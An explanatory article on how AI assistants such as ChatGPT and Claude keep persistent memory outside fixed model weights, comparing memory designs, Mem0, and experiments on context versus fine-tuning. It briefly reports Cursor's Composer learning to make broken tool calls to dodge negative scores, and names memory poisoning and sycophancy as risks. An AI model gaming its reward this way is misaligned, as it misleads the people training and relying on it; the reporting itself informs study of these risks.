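# Persistent memory instead of weight updates: how AI assistants adapt while the model stays fixed

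## What is persistent memory, and how does it differ from retraining a model?

Persistent memory is information that an AI assistant stores outside its language model and adds to the model's input in later conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have it. The assistant may refer to a returning user's profession or the project she was working on last week, but the model writing the replies is the same one that answers everyone else and has not changed since its release.

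### Weights and context

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects the next, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully to its input. Everything the model can do unaided, from conjugating French verbs to refusing a dangerous request, comes from its weights.

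The developer freezes a model's weights before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The result is a base model, one set of weights that all users of a product share. It doesn't learn from their conversations, so praising an answer leaves the weights unchanged. Transformer considers this a good thing for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every piece of feedback.

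The context, however, can change with each request. It is the text the model receives when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and gives a limit of one million tokens for current Claude models (a token is a word or a piece of one). Persistent memory depends on a model's ability to pick up a new task from text in its context without further training, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020.

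A conversation has continuity only because software resends it with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs call Claude as "stateless", meaning that each request must contain the full history. In its example, a first request with a two-word greeting takes 12 tokens. The second takes 30 because it repeats the greeting and the reply before adding a question. A developer may insert replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no record of its own to compare them with. A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but only until five minutes after the last request. A new conversation starts with a new context, and nothing from the old one reaches the model unless something carries text across.

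With a context window of a million tokens, the software could sometimes just resend everything the user has ever written. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* that LoCoMo, a test for memory systems, spreads its material over 35 sessions but totals only about 20,000 tokens, so a model could read all of it at once. But someone who works with an assistant every day will eventually outgrow any window. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up, an effect known as context rot, so there is reason to select what goes in well before the window is full.

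### Three ways to change after release

A system can change in three ways after release. The developer can replace the model with a newer one, the system can store text and reuse it, or the weights of the model already in service can change.

The familiar way to update an assistant is to replace its model with a newly trained one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model of that name came out on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June, so its weights contain no news from July. Developers don't have to train each new model from scratch. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe that continues training a model on new text mixed with a little of the old. This let models of up to 10 billion weights absorb new material with almost no loss on the original. But everyone gets the same new model, so releasing one is a poor way to record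 one person's change of address.

With persistent memory, the system saves text from one conversation and adds it to the context of another, without changing the model's weights. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

Changing a model's weights while it is in service is mostly limited to research, although Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, comes close to it in a product. According to daily.dev's summary of a Cursor post, the company retrains its Composer model on billions of tokens of real user interactions and ships a new version every five hours. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3 percent. Composer also learned to make broken calls to outside software, because these avoided a negative score. Composer is perhaps best seen as a series of models that replace one another very quickly. Downes (2026)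 comments on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that adjusts its own weights. They tested the model by having it repair a damaged version, which is a different task from learning about a user.

Retraining has a long-standing problem called catastrophic forgetting. New training changes the same weights that hold a model's earlier abilities, so the model can lose them. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which models with 1 to 7 billion weights lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning continued. In other experiments they cite, training on one task after another also weakened the effects of safety training.

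Stored text is intermediate between a frozen system and a weight change because it outlasts the session but leaves the model fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, orders systems by what carries the adaptation: a frozen system that carries nothing over, a system that adapts within a session through its context, one that writes to an external store, and one whose parameters (chiefly its weights) change. The paper doesn't count ordinary new releases as continual learning, since they are neither continuous nor autonomous. The resources an external store requires are also intermediate. Hou and colleagues observe that text is easy to write and easy for people to read, but the system has to retrieve it for every use. Storing information in weights takes the most resources and gives the most stable recall.

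Researchers disagree over whether this amounts to learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats a chatbot's recall of a name as a lookup. *Learning on the Job* (2026), by The Memory Company, takes the other side and reports experiments with two frozen models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, in which a memory system turned each past task into short written rules. On the first trial, the models did no better than they did without the memory, but they did better as the store filled. The disagreement shrinks if the learning is attributed to the combined system of model and store, since the model itself did not learn.

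### The memory cycle

During or after a conversation, the system extracts what seems worth keeping, usually with the help of a language model, and writes it as memory entries. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user planning a trip to Tokyo. The system writes one entry for her preference for trains and few transfers, and another recording that she accepted an itinerary. It then stores each entry in a database and reconciles it with existing entries. When a later question arrives, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant and uses them simply by placing them in the context before the model answers. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes much the same cycle and adds that a system need not run every step each time.

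In symbols, the first two steps are

M′ = W(M, c)

where c is the conversation, M is everything in the store beforehand, W is the procedure that writes and reconciles entries, and M′ (read "M prime") is the store afterwards. The last two steps are

y = f(q, R(M′, q); θ)

Here q is the new question, R is the retrieval procedure, and R(M′, q) is the part of the store that it selects for that question. θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, f for the computation the model performs with them, and y for the answer. θ is the same before and after. Jiang and colleagues give a fuller version of this formula and also stress that memory affects behaviour through the retrieval term and never through a change to θ.

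If R returns nothing, the answer is the same one the base model would have given without memory. An entry that R never selects has no effect, even if it is still in the database, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls "functional forgetting". The store can also change while the user is away, because internal operations such as merging old entries don't require a new conversation. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) includes a term for these operations in its version of the first formula.

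A weight update looks different:

θ′ = θ + Δθ, and then y = f(q; θ′)

Δθ ("delta theta") is the change to the weights. In ordinary training, a program measures the model's error on a set of examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. The second formula has no M or R because whatever the conversation contributed is now somewhere in θ′, mixed with everything else.

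Memory designs differ in how they choose what enters the context. In retrieval-based memory, the system searches past text or entries and adds only the relevant ones. A common method converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the handful of entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. In summary memory, the system condenses past conversations into a running description and adds it to the context for every question. Retrieval can miss an entry that is only indirectly connected to the question, while summary memory can permanently lose a detail when the system rewrites the description.

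Both kinds differ from plain document search, which also feeds retrieved text to a model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on who writes the stored text. A document search reads a collection that other people maintain, whereas a system with memory fills its store from its own conversations, so what it saves affects its later responses.

### One fact by both routes

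Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to her bank and mentions that she has just moved from Leeds to Glasgow. The store already contains the entry "Lives in Leeds". Extraction produces a new entry, "Moved from Leeds to Glasgow, November 2026", and the system has to detect that it overrides the old one. If it fails to, M′ contains both entries and a later answer may use either. When she asks for a nearby dentist the next week, the system should retrieve the new entry, and the model should read it along with her question and suggest looking in Glasgow.

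The only change is a line of text attached to her account. If the product keeps accounts separate, another user who asks about dentists gets the same answer as before. To reverse the change, she or the company deletes or corrects the line. Ding and colleagues caution that summaries and search indexes made from an entry can retain its content after the entry is deleted, so a thorough deletion has to include those too.

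Retraining would instead store the same fact in the model's weights. The developer turns the user's sentence into training examples, say a few dozen differently worded questions about where she lives, each with Glasgow as the answer, and trains the model until it gives that answer reliably. Training shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, so no line of text in the model records the move, and nobody can identify which weights encode Glasgow. If those weights belong to the base model, every user now gets the changed model, θ′, along with any side effects. Even a successful edit of a single fact can degrade unrelated abilities, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*. An adapter, a small detachable set of extra weights trained for her alone, would confine the change to her. The advantage of changing the weights is that the fact no longer depends on retrieval, since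 θ′ is used for every answer.

Retraining is much harder to reverse. A developer who kept a copy of θ can restore it, but the model then loses everything else it has learned since. Removing only the one fact would mean changing the right weights by the right amounts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to brain surgery and writes that nobody knows how to do it reliably.

A line in memory is easy to delete, but adding memory to an assistant removes a safeguard. A misunderstanding or malicious instruction would otherwise stop influencing the model when the conversation ends. Ding and colleagues argue that, once stored, it can resurface months later, when checking only the current conversation would not repair the damage. Even with fixed weights, stored text can cause drift (unchosen change that builds up with use), encourage sycophancy (agreement or flattery when the user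 needs correction or an independent view), and allow memory poisoning (causing a system to store false or harmful entries that influence later conversations).

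## How do ChatGPT and Claude remember their users?

The memory designs of ChatGPT and Claude differ mainly in who writes the stored text and when. OpenAI started in 2024 with a list of entries that users largely dictated, and later switched to a background process that rewrites a profile of each user. Anthropic first let Claude search old conversations, then added a summary that its software updated daily. Since summer 2026, Claude has taken notes during conversations.

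### ChatGPT's list of saved memories

OpenAI began testing the first version of ChatGPT's memory with a small share of users in February 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Each saved memory was an entry in a list, separate from the conversation it came from.

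The feature became generally available in April 2024. OpenAI later described the feature's faults in *Dreaming*, the post that introduced its replacement. ChatGPT saved memories only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Many entries also became wrong or irrelevant over time.

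In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as the list, and it now counts this as the first version of dreaming. Paying subscribers got the feature first, and free users got a lighter version in June that gave only short-term continuity. According to Willison's September 2025 blog post *Claude Memory*, ChatGPT's software put details of previous conversations into the context at the start of every new one. These included a record of recent chats, with a timestamp, a topic and some of the user's messages for each, but not ChatGPT's replies. Willison was glad the replies were left out. When a model gets stuck on a programming problem, he opens a new chat to get rid of the failed attempts, and he had worried that memory would bring them back.

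### How dreaming works

OpenAI released ChatGPT's current memory system on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026). A background process goes through many of a user's chats and writes the text that later conversations draw on. It can pick up things the user mentioned only in passing and never asked it to remember. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this text is a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, whereas the old system kept a bulleted list. ChatGPT has therefore moved from separate memory entries towards summary memory.

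Dreaming also revises facts that depend on the date. Suppose a user says in May that she is going to Singapore in July. The old list would have kept that sentence unchanged, so in September it could still have described the trip as upcoming. Once the trip is over, dreaming changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which stays true because it includes the year. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for takeaway food. With a stale memory, ChatGPT tells the user that it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests places there that open all night, whereas with a current memory it suggests restaurants near the user's home in California.

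OpenAI doesn't explain what evidence the process needs before it makes such a revision. If the process relied only on dates and a user cancelled a trip without telling ChatGPT, her profile would still list the trip as one she took.

The profile is only one of several sources. *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, also lists past chats, saved memories, files, connected applications such as Gmail, and custom instructions that the user writes herself. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when this is likely to improve the answer. It can also use what it finds to word a web search, for example by adding her city or diet to a query about restaurants. The current design therefore combines summary memory with some retrieval. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can switch back to the old list.

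Processing every user's past conversations takes a lot of computing. OpenAI reports that it had to cut the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five before it could offer them a version it considered good enough.

### OpenAI's three evaluations

OpenAI tested whether memory in its Plus and Pro subscriptions could recall facts about the user when a prompt called for them, follow the user's preferences, and stay accurate over time. It compared the saved memories of 2024, the 2025 mix of saved memories and early dreaming, and the 2026 system. In OpenAI's illustration of recall, an underwater photographer asks what he needs to buy for automatic flash control. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names a part that fits his camera housing. The preference test checks, for instance, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones.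 In the test of accuracy over time, the right answer depends on how much time has passed.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that between 2025 and 2026 ChatGPT's recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, preference-following from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. The Decoder's figures match wherever the two overlap, and it also gives 2024 scores of 41.5% for recall and 31.4% for preference-following. OpenAI's post shows the scores in charts, and its text confirms the comparison and that all three scores rose. Windows Report calls the third measure "long-term accuracy", which is broader than what OpenAI tested.

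In a year, failures of recall nearly halved, from about 32 in 100 to 17, and so did failures on time-dependent prompts, from 48 to 25. But the new system still gets a quarter of the time-dependent prompts wrong, and it fails to apply a preference in more than a quarter of cases.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from memory. OpenAI designed the tests itself and didn't report in its post how many prompts it used or whether the same base model answered them each year. ChatGPT's models also improved over this period, and a better model makes better use of the same stored text, so some of the gain may come from new weights.

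### Claude's search, summary and topics

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude's first memory feature, which let Claude look up past chats when a user asked it to but did not write any memories (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Willison got Claude to list its tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a request, and found two new ones. One searched old conversations for a subject, and the other fetched the most recent conversations. Every chat began blank, and Claude worked from the raw conversations instead of summaries.

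Paying users still have this search. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a user can ask something like "What did we discuss about the budget?" and the software retrieves relevant passages from earlier chats. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can tell when it happens. This is close to the simplest form of retrieval-based memory, and it keeps the original wording.

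Anthropic released Claude's automatic memory to business teams in September 2025 and to paying individuals that October, when Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) covered it. Claude condensed the user's chats into a single summary, which the software refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to every new chat outside a project. Because of this delay, if a client moved a deadline in the morning, a chat that afternoon could still start from the old date unless the user had explicitly told Claude to remember the change. A small number of organisations still have this version.

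Claude now saves memory during the chat as a set of individual topics. McNeal (2026) reported the change on 25 August in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*. Claude chooses what to save, and users can also tell it to remember something. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation.

Writing memories at once also has a drawback. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that it removes the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping. Anthropic's help page describes no background review comparable to dreaming, so a topic might still describe a trip as upcoming after it has ended, until a later conversation touches on it. Claude could still infer from a date in the text that the trip is over. The page also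 does not specify whether all topics enter the context of a new chat or only the relevant ones.

### Projects, Cowork and sensitive subjects

A project in Claude is a workspace that groups the chats about one piece of work. When Anthropic introduced memory in 2025, it promised a separate memory for each project, so that product plans, for example, would stay apart from creative writing. Under the current, looser rule, a chat in a project uses that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. New notes go into the project's memory, and chats outside projects can use them too.

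A consultant might have one project for each of two clients. Claude keeps the two projects' memories apart, but a general chat may draw on either of them. To separate a project fully, she has to turn off its "Use account memory" setting. Claude's search is more strictly limited, covering either the chats outside projects or those within a single project. ChatGPT offers a project-only memory that prevents chats in a project from referencing those outside it, and vice versa.

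Cowork, Anthropic's agent for carrying out tasks on a computer, has the same memory as chat, as Anthropic announced in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If Claude has learned in chat who a user's manager is and how he likes updates written, she can ask Cowork to draft an update for him without explaining either. What comes up during the task is also available later in chat. Cowork uses memory only in sessions that run on Anthropic's servers, not in those that run on the user's own computer.

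By default, Claude leaves sensitive subjects out of memory, including health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. Users can choose to include them, for example to avoid explaining a medical condition in every chat. Claude saves these subjects from then on, but doesn't go back over earlier chats, and it shows a notice each time it saves one. Old versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects there. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved.

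Claude's memory excludes some information whatever the user chooses. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* mentions social security numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and Anthropic's help page adds financial account numbers. Once Claude has used a person's linked bank accounts in a chat, it should not save anything from that chat or search the chat later.

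OpenAI is less categorical about sensitive information. In 2024 it said it would steer ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health information unless the user explicitly asked. On its current help page, it warns that ChatGPT may remember sensitive information that users share, and recommends a temporary chat without personalisation for anything they want to keep out of memory.

### The memory files of Claude Code

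Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a more visible form of memory, stored in ordinary text files. Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, distinguishes files that the programmer writes from files that Claude writes. The programmer's file, CLAUDE.md, contains standing instructions, such as how to indent code or which tests to run before saving a change. Claude records what it learns while working in its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. These might include the cause of a recurring bug or a preference the programmer expressed by correcting it.

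Auto memory consists of an index, MEMORY.md, and separate topic files. At the start of each session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The topic files don't load until Claude opens them. If a programmer asks Claude to remember that some tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program, Claude saves a note, and the index lists the file that contains it. When a test fails a week later, Claude can find the file in the index and open it. But if the index has grown to 300 lines and the entry is on line 250, the entry no longer loads at the start, and the note has no effect unless Claude happens to read the rest of the index.

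CLAUDE.md has no such cut-off, but Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably. Several of these files can apply to the same session, such as one from the company, one for the programmer's personal habits and one for the project. The software joins them, starting with the broadest, and none replaces another. If two contradict each other, Claude may follow either.

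Even when the files agree, they don't guarantee what Claude will do. They enter the context as a message, which Claude tries to follow, but Anthropic warns that it may not always succeed, especially when an instruction is vague. For a rule that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a small script that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. Preferences stored in ChatGPT's profile or in one of Claude's topics presumably have the same limitation, since they also reach the model as text it can misread or overlook.

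When a session becomes too long, Claude Code condenses it and can lose instructions from early in the chat. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, which restores any instructions saved there in full. Colleagues can share a project's CLAUDE.md along with the code, whereas auto memory stays on one machine.

### How Mem0 turns conversations into facts

OpenAI and Anthropic describe extraction in their chat products only in outline. Mem0, an open-source memory system that developers can add to their own assistants, shows the details. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe the original version, which begins with a new pair of messages, usually one from the user and one from the assistant. A language model receives

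P = (S, recent messages, mₜ₋₁, mₜ)

where mₜ is the newest message, mₜ₋₁ is the one before it and S is a summary of the whole conversation so far. In their experiments the recent messages were the previous ten. The model then extracts a set of short facts from the new pair:

Ω = φ(P) = {ω₁, ω₂, …, ωₙ}

φ (phi) stands for the extraction step and each ω (omega) for one candidate fact. The summary and the earlier messages are there to make the new pair intelligible. A reply such as "Yes, but no dairy" means little without the question about dinner that came before it.

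For each candidate fact, the software next retrieves the ten stored entries closest in meaning and gives them to the language model. The model chooses whether to add the fact as a new entry, update an existing entry with extra detail, delete an entry that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. For the user who moved from Leeds to Glasgow, it should delete "Lives in Leeds". No fixed rule defines a contradiction, so the contents of the store depend on the model's judgement each time.

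Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on LoCoMo, using ten conversations of about 26,000 tokens each, with about 200 questions per conversation. Another language model graded the answers. Giving the answering model the entire conversation produced the best score, 72.9%. Mem0 scored 66.9%, and the best ordinary document search scored 61.0%. But Mem0 gave the model only about 1,800 tokens per question, and 95% of its answers arrived within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when the model received the full conversation.

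Mem0's developers also tested ChatGPT's saved memories, which scored 52.9% overall and only 21.7% on questions about time. Most of the entries had no date, even though the developers had asked for one. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT today, because the developers ran the comparison themselves, with a small model (GPT-4o mini), on a design that OpenAI has since replaced. The missing dates do help explain why dreaming puts the year into "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

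Mem0 has since stopped overwriting stored facts. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates sometimes erased important parts of the original fact and that deletions removed information the user needed later. The new version makes a single pass and only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both facts, so an assistant can connect "your old neighborhood" with New York and still recommend a restaurant in San Francisco. Dreaming gets a similar result for the Singapore trip by rewriting one sentence to preserve the past event, though a rewrite can lose details.

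The redesign also stores the assistant's statements as facts. If the assistant reports that it has booked a flight for 3 March, Mem0 now records the booking, which the old version often ignored. On the LongMemEval test, the score for questions about what the assistant had said rose from 46.4% to 98.2%. ChatGPT's 2025 design, by contrast, kept the assistant's replies out, a choice Willison welcomed. Storing the replies helps an assistant remember things like bookings, but it also stores the assistant's mistakes.

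The new version scored 92.5% on LoCoMo and the old one 71.4%, with the largest gain on questions about time. Mem0 measured this on its paid service and warns that the open-source version may score differently. Because the new version keeps everything, the answering model also has to resolve conflicts between entries. The new version scored only 35.7% on the contradiction-resolution category of BEAM, a test with much longer histories, when those histories were a million tokens long. Mem0 published no BEAM scores for the old version, so it isn't clear whether deleting entries would have worked better.

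### The designs compared

In nearly all of these designs, a language model chooses at least some of what the system stores. The exceptions are CLAUDE.md, where the programmer normally decides what to include, and Claude's chat search, which searches the unaltered conversations.

| Design | Who chooses the content | When | Form | How it reaches the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories (2024) | The user, or ChatGPT on a strong cue | During the chat | List of short entries | ChatGPT draws on the list in later chats |
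| ChatGPT dreaming (2026) | A background process | Repeatedly, as chats accumulate and time passes | Prose profile in categories | ChatGPT uses what seems relevant to the reply |
| Claude chat search (2025) | Nobody; the chats stay as they are | No separate writing step | Raw conversations | Claude searches, usually when the user refers back |
| Claude summary (2025) | Claude, with edits by the user | Every 24 hours | One running summary | Present in every new chat outside a project |
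| Claude topics (2026) | Claude, or the user on request | During the chat | Separate topics | Available from the next conversation |
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | The programmer | At any time | Text file of instructions | Main files load in full each session |
| Claude Code, auto memory | Claude, or the programmer on request | During the session | Index and topic files | Start of the index loads; Claude opens other files as needed |
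| Mem0 (2026) | A language model | After new messages | Short facts, with old ones kept | Search by meaning, keywords and names |

Text that loads every time takes up context space that the conversation could use, so Claude Code cuts off its index at 200 lines. Search avoids that limit. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on the chat history that ChatGPT can refer to, and Mem0 supplies just under 7,000 tokens per question whether the history contains one million or ten million tokens. But a larger store contains more entries that resemble the right one. Mem0's overall score on BEAM fell from 64.1% at one million tokens to 48.6% at ten million, and its score on questions about the order of events fell from 53.6% to 20.2%.

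## What can a model learn from stored text, and what needs changed weights?

Researchers have mostly studied stored text and weight updates separately, with different tasks and different models. A few experiments since 2025 have given the same model the same information both as text in its context and through weight updates. In most of them, the model did better with the text, though the margin depended a lot on what it had to learn.

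### Facts and what follows from them

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) used invented facts so that the model could not already know the answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received the facts either in its context or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

One dataset describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, every training sentence gives the name before the description, such as one that names Daphne Barrington and then says she directed *A Journey Through Time*. The test gives a description and asks the model to choose the right name from four. Gemini almost always chose correctly with the dataset in its context, but after fine-tuning on the same sentences it almost never did, which is much worse than guessing. The training set also included celebrities whose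 names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description.

Suppose a user mentions that Priya is her accountant. With that sentence in context, an assistant can answer both "Who is Priya?" and "Who is my accountant?" If the assistant had instead learned the sentence only through training, it might answer the first question but not the second. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

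The gap was smaller when the facts were nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was large again for syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp because all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. The model drew these conclusions far more reliably from context than after fine-tuning. In a richer dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with made-up names, the model got some reversals right after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because other facts in the training text supported the same answer. Neither method helped much when the model had only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to.

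Better training text can close much of this gap. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the data in context and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they then added to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did as well as putting the data in context on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests. The model still reasoned in context, but it did so before training and before anyone knew which questions users would ask.

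A memory system rarely supplies all the relevant facts at once, a problem this experiment largely avoided. If one entry records that a user's sister is allergic to nuts and another that she is coming to dinner on Friday, answering a question about Friday's menu requires both, but retrieval may find only the second. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't simply put everything in context either. They cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size for the in-context tests because the model performed worse as the context grew.

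### Skills learned on the job

Familiarity with a codebase is harder to write down than a fact. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could pick up such knowledge from its own work. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, and attempted 109 tasks in four environments. It fixed bugs in the software library xarray, organised files through simulated apps, took measurements in a text-based laboratory and repaired queries to a financial database.

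The agent made 16 attempts at each new task before it could learn anything from that task, and only these attempts counted towards its score. Any improvement therefore had to come from earlier tasks. In the context condition, the software put transcripts of earlier attempts in front of the agent, without summarising them. In the weights condition, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO updated an adapter after each round of attempts. It compares every attempt with the average of its round:

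Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward over the round. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

| Environment | No adaptation | Adapter only | Transcripts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray bugs | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| File tasks in apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
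| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

These are average success rates over five task orders. The transcript columns use the policy with the best overall average, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full. Another training method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, gave a slightly lower average than no adaptation.

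The formula may partly explain why the adapter gained so little on the xarray bugs. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, for example because they all fail, every A is zero and the adapter learns nothing. A transcript of a failed attempt can still show where the relevant code is, and the best transcript policy for those bugs kept failed attempts and reached 39.4%. On the database, however, the adapter alone did marginally better than the transcripts. That environment had twice as many tasks as any other, so weight updates may need longer to become useful.

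Transcripts also made the agent careless. It almost stopped looking up how to use the apps, which was reasonable because the transcripts already contained the procedure. But it also increasingly submitted database repairs without running any queries to test them. Adding GRPO made it test repairs again without bringing back the unnecessary lookups. In another task, the agent had to split an electricity bill among roommates. With transcripts alone, it requested the payments and finished. When GRPO was added, it read the requests back before finishing.

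*Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) separates the experience of phone-operating agents into four kinds of item. Locators give the position of a button or field, procedures are short sequences of steps, state facts are conditions that must hold before an action works, and lessons pair a failed action with one that later succeeded. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights received the same items either as notes in context or as training data for an adapter.

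Wu and colleagues found that on new tasks in a simulated phone, storing locators in the weights rather than in context raised success by 4.9 percentage points. Procedures did 4.2 points better in context, and state facts 4.1. Lessons did 1.5 points better in the weights, but that difference was too small to be sure of in half the comparisons. Two properties of an item predicted where it would do better: how often it came up in unrelated tasks, and how much its usefulness depended on the current screen. The location of a weather app's search field is always useful and doesn't change, so it suits the weights. The knowledge that tapping "Add" saves a city helps on only one screen, so it suits context. Using these properties to choose where to store each kind of item raised success by an average of 3.5 points over storing everything in whichever single place worked better.

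Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, found a much wider gap with a simulated robot arm. A model looked at the scene and chose a target position for the arm. An attempt succeeded if the arm came within five centimetres of a cube. Tu trained adapters on successful and unsuccessful attempts by a model that had access to notes and pictures from its past. Including lessons from those notes in the training text raised success by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. Giving the notes to a model with an already trained adapter, without changing its weights, raised success by 34 points. The original model with notes and no adapter reached 48%, so the adapter seems to have contributed little.

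Tu registered the hypotheses and tests before training, which makes the weak result for training harder to dismiss, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from training. The 34-point comparison was not one of the main registered tests; the registered version compared two different adapters and gave 23 points. On a harder task, the advantage of notes fell to 6 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Tu tentatively suggests that training taught every adapter the same average correction, whereas a retrieved note supplied the correction for the specific case.

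The same distinction might apply to preferences, which these experiments didn't test. An adapter could plausibly learn to give short answers to a user who always wants them. If she wants British spelling for one client and American spelling for another, a line of text can state that condition. The model may still overlook the line, as ChatGPT sometimes did in OpenAI's tests.

An adapter alone often does poorly on tasks unlike its training data. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that learned from easy tasks in two text-based worlds and were then tested on harder ones. Performance on the harder tasks often collapsed when agents had only a LoRA adapter, and the best results generally came from adapters trained to use retrieved examples. *Harness the Memory* (2026) compares 11 memory methods, including weight updates, and finds no overall winner. Broad retrieval helped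 with factual questions but could harm a sequence of decisions by distracting the model from what mattered for the next action.

### How much each route can hold

A text store can grow almost without limit, whereas the developer fixes an adapter's size before training starts. In the LoRA type, the original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and training adjusts two much thinner matrices beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

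x is the input to a layer and h is the output. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. The matrix A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. With a rank of 16, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original number.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters on invented telephone directories and on false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy. Higher-rank adapters held more, but at every rank accuracy dropped once there was too much to store. A directory of 64,000 tokens was too much for a single large adapter, and the model also did worse with the whole directory in its context. Many small adapters, each holding part of the directory, stayed accurate when the test always switched on the right one. In a test on scientific papers, a realistic method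 of choosing the adapter made enough mistakes to cancel the benefit. Dividing knowledge among adapters therefore brings back the retrieval problem that storing it in weights was supposed to avoid.

Back and colleagues also tested comprehension of long documents, using the QuALITY reading test. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 32.0% without the text and 42.4% with an adapter trained on it. It scored 63.8% when given retrieved passages instead, and 70.2% with the full text in context. Adding three merged adapters to the full text raised the score of a Qwen model of the same size from 72.9% to 76.3%, but lowered the Llama model's score by a point.

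Exact wording is a particular difficulty for weights. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to reproduce texts word for word and found that the result followed a simple law:

ΔL = C · rᵅ · ℓ⁻ᵝ + b

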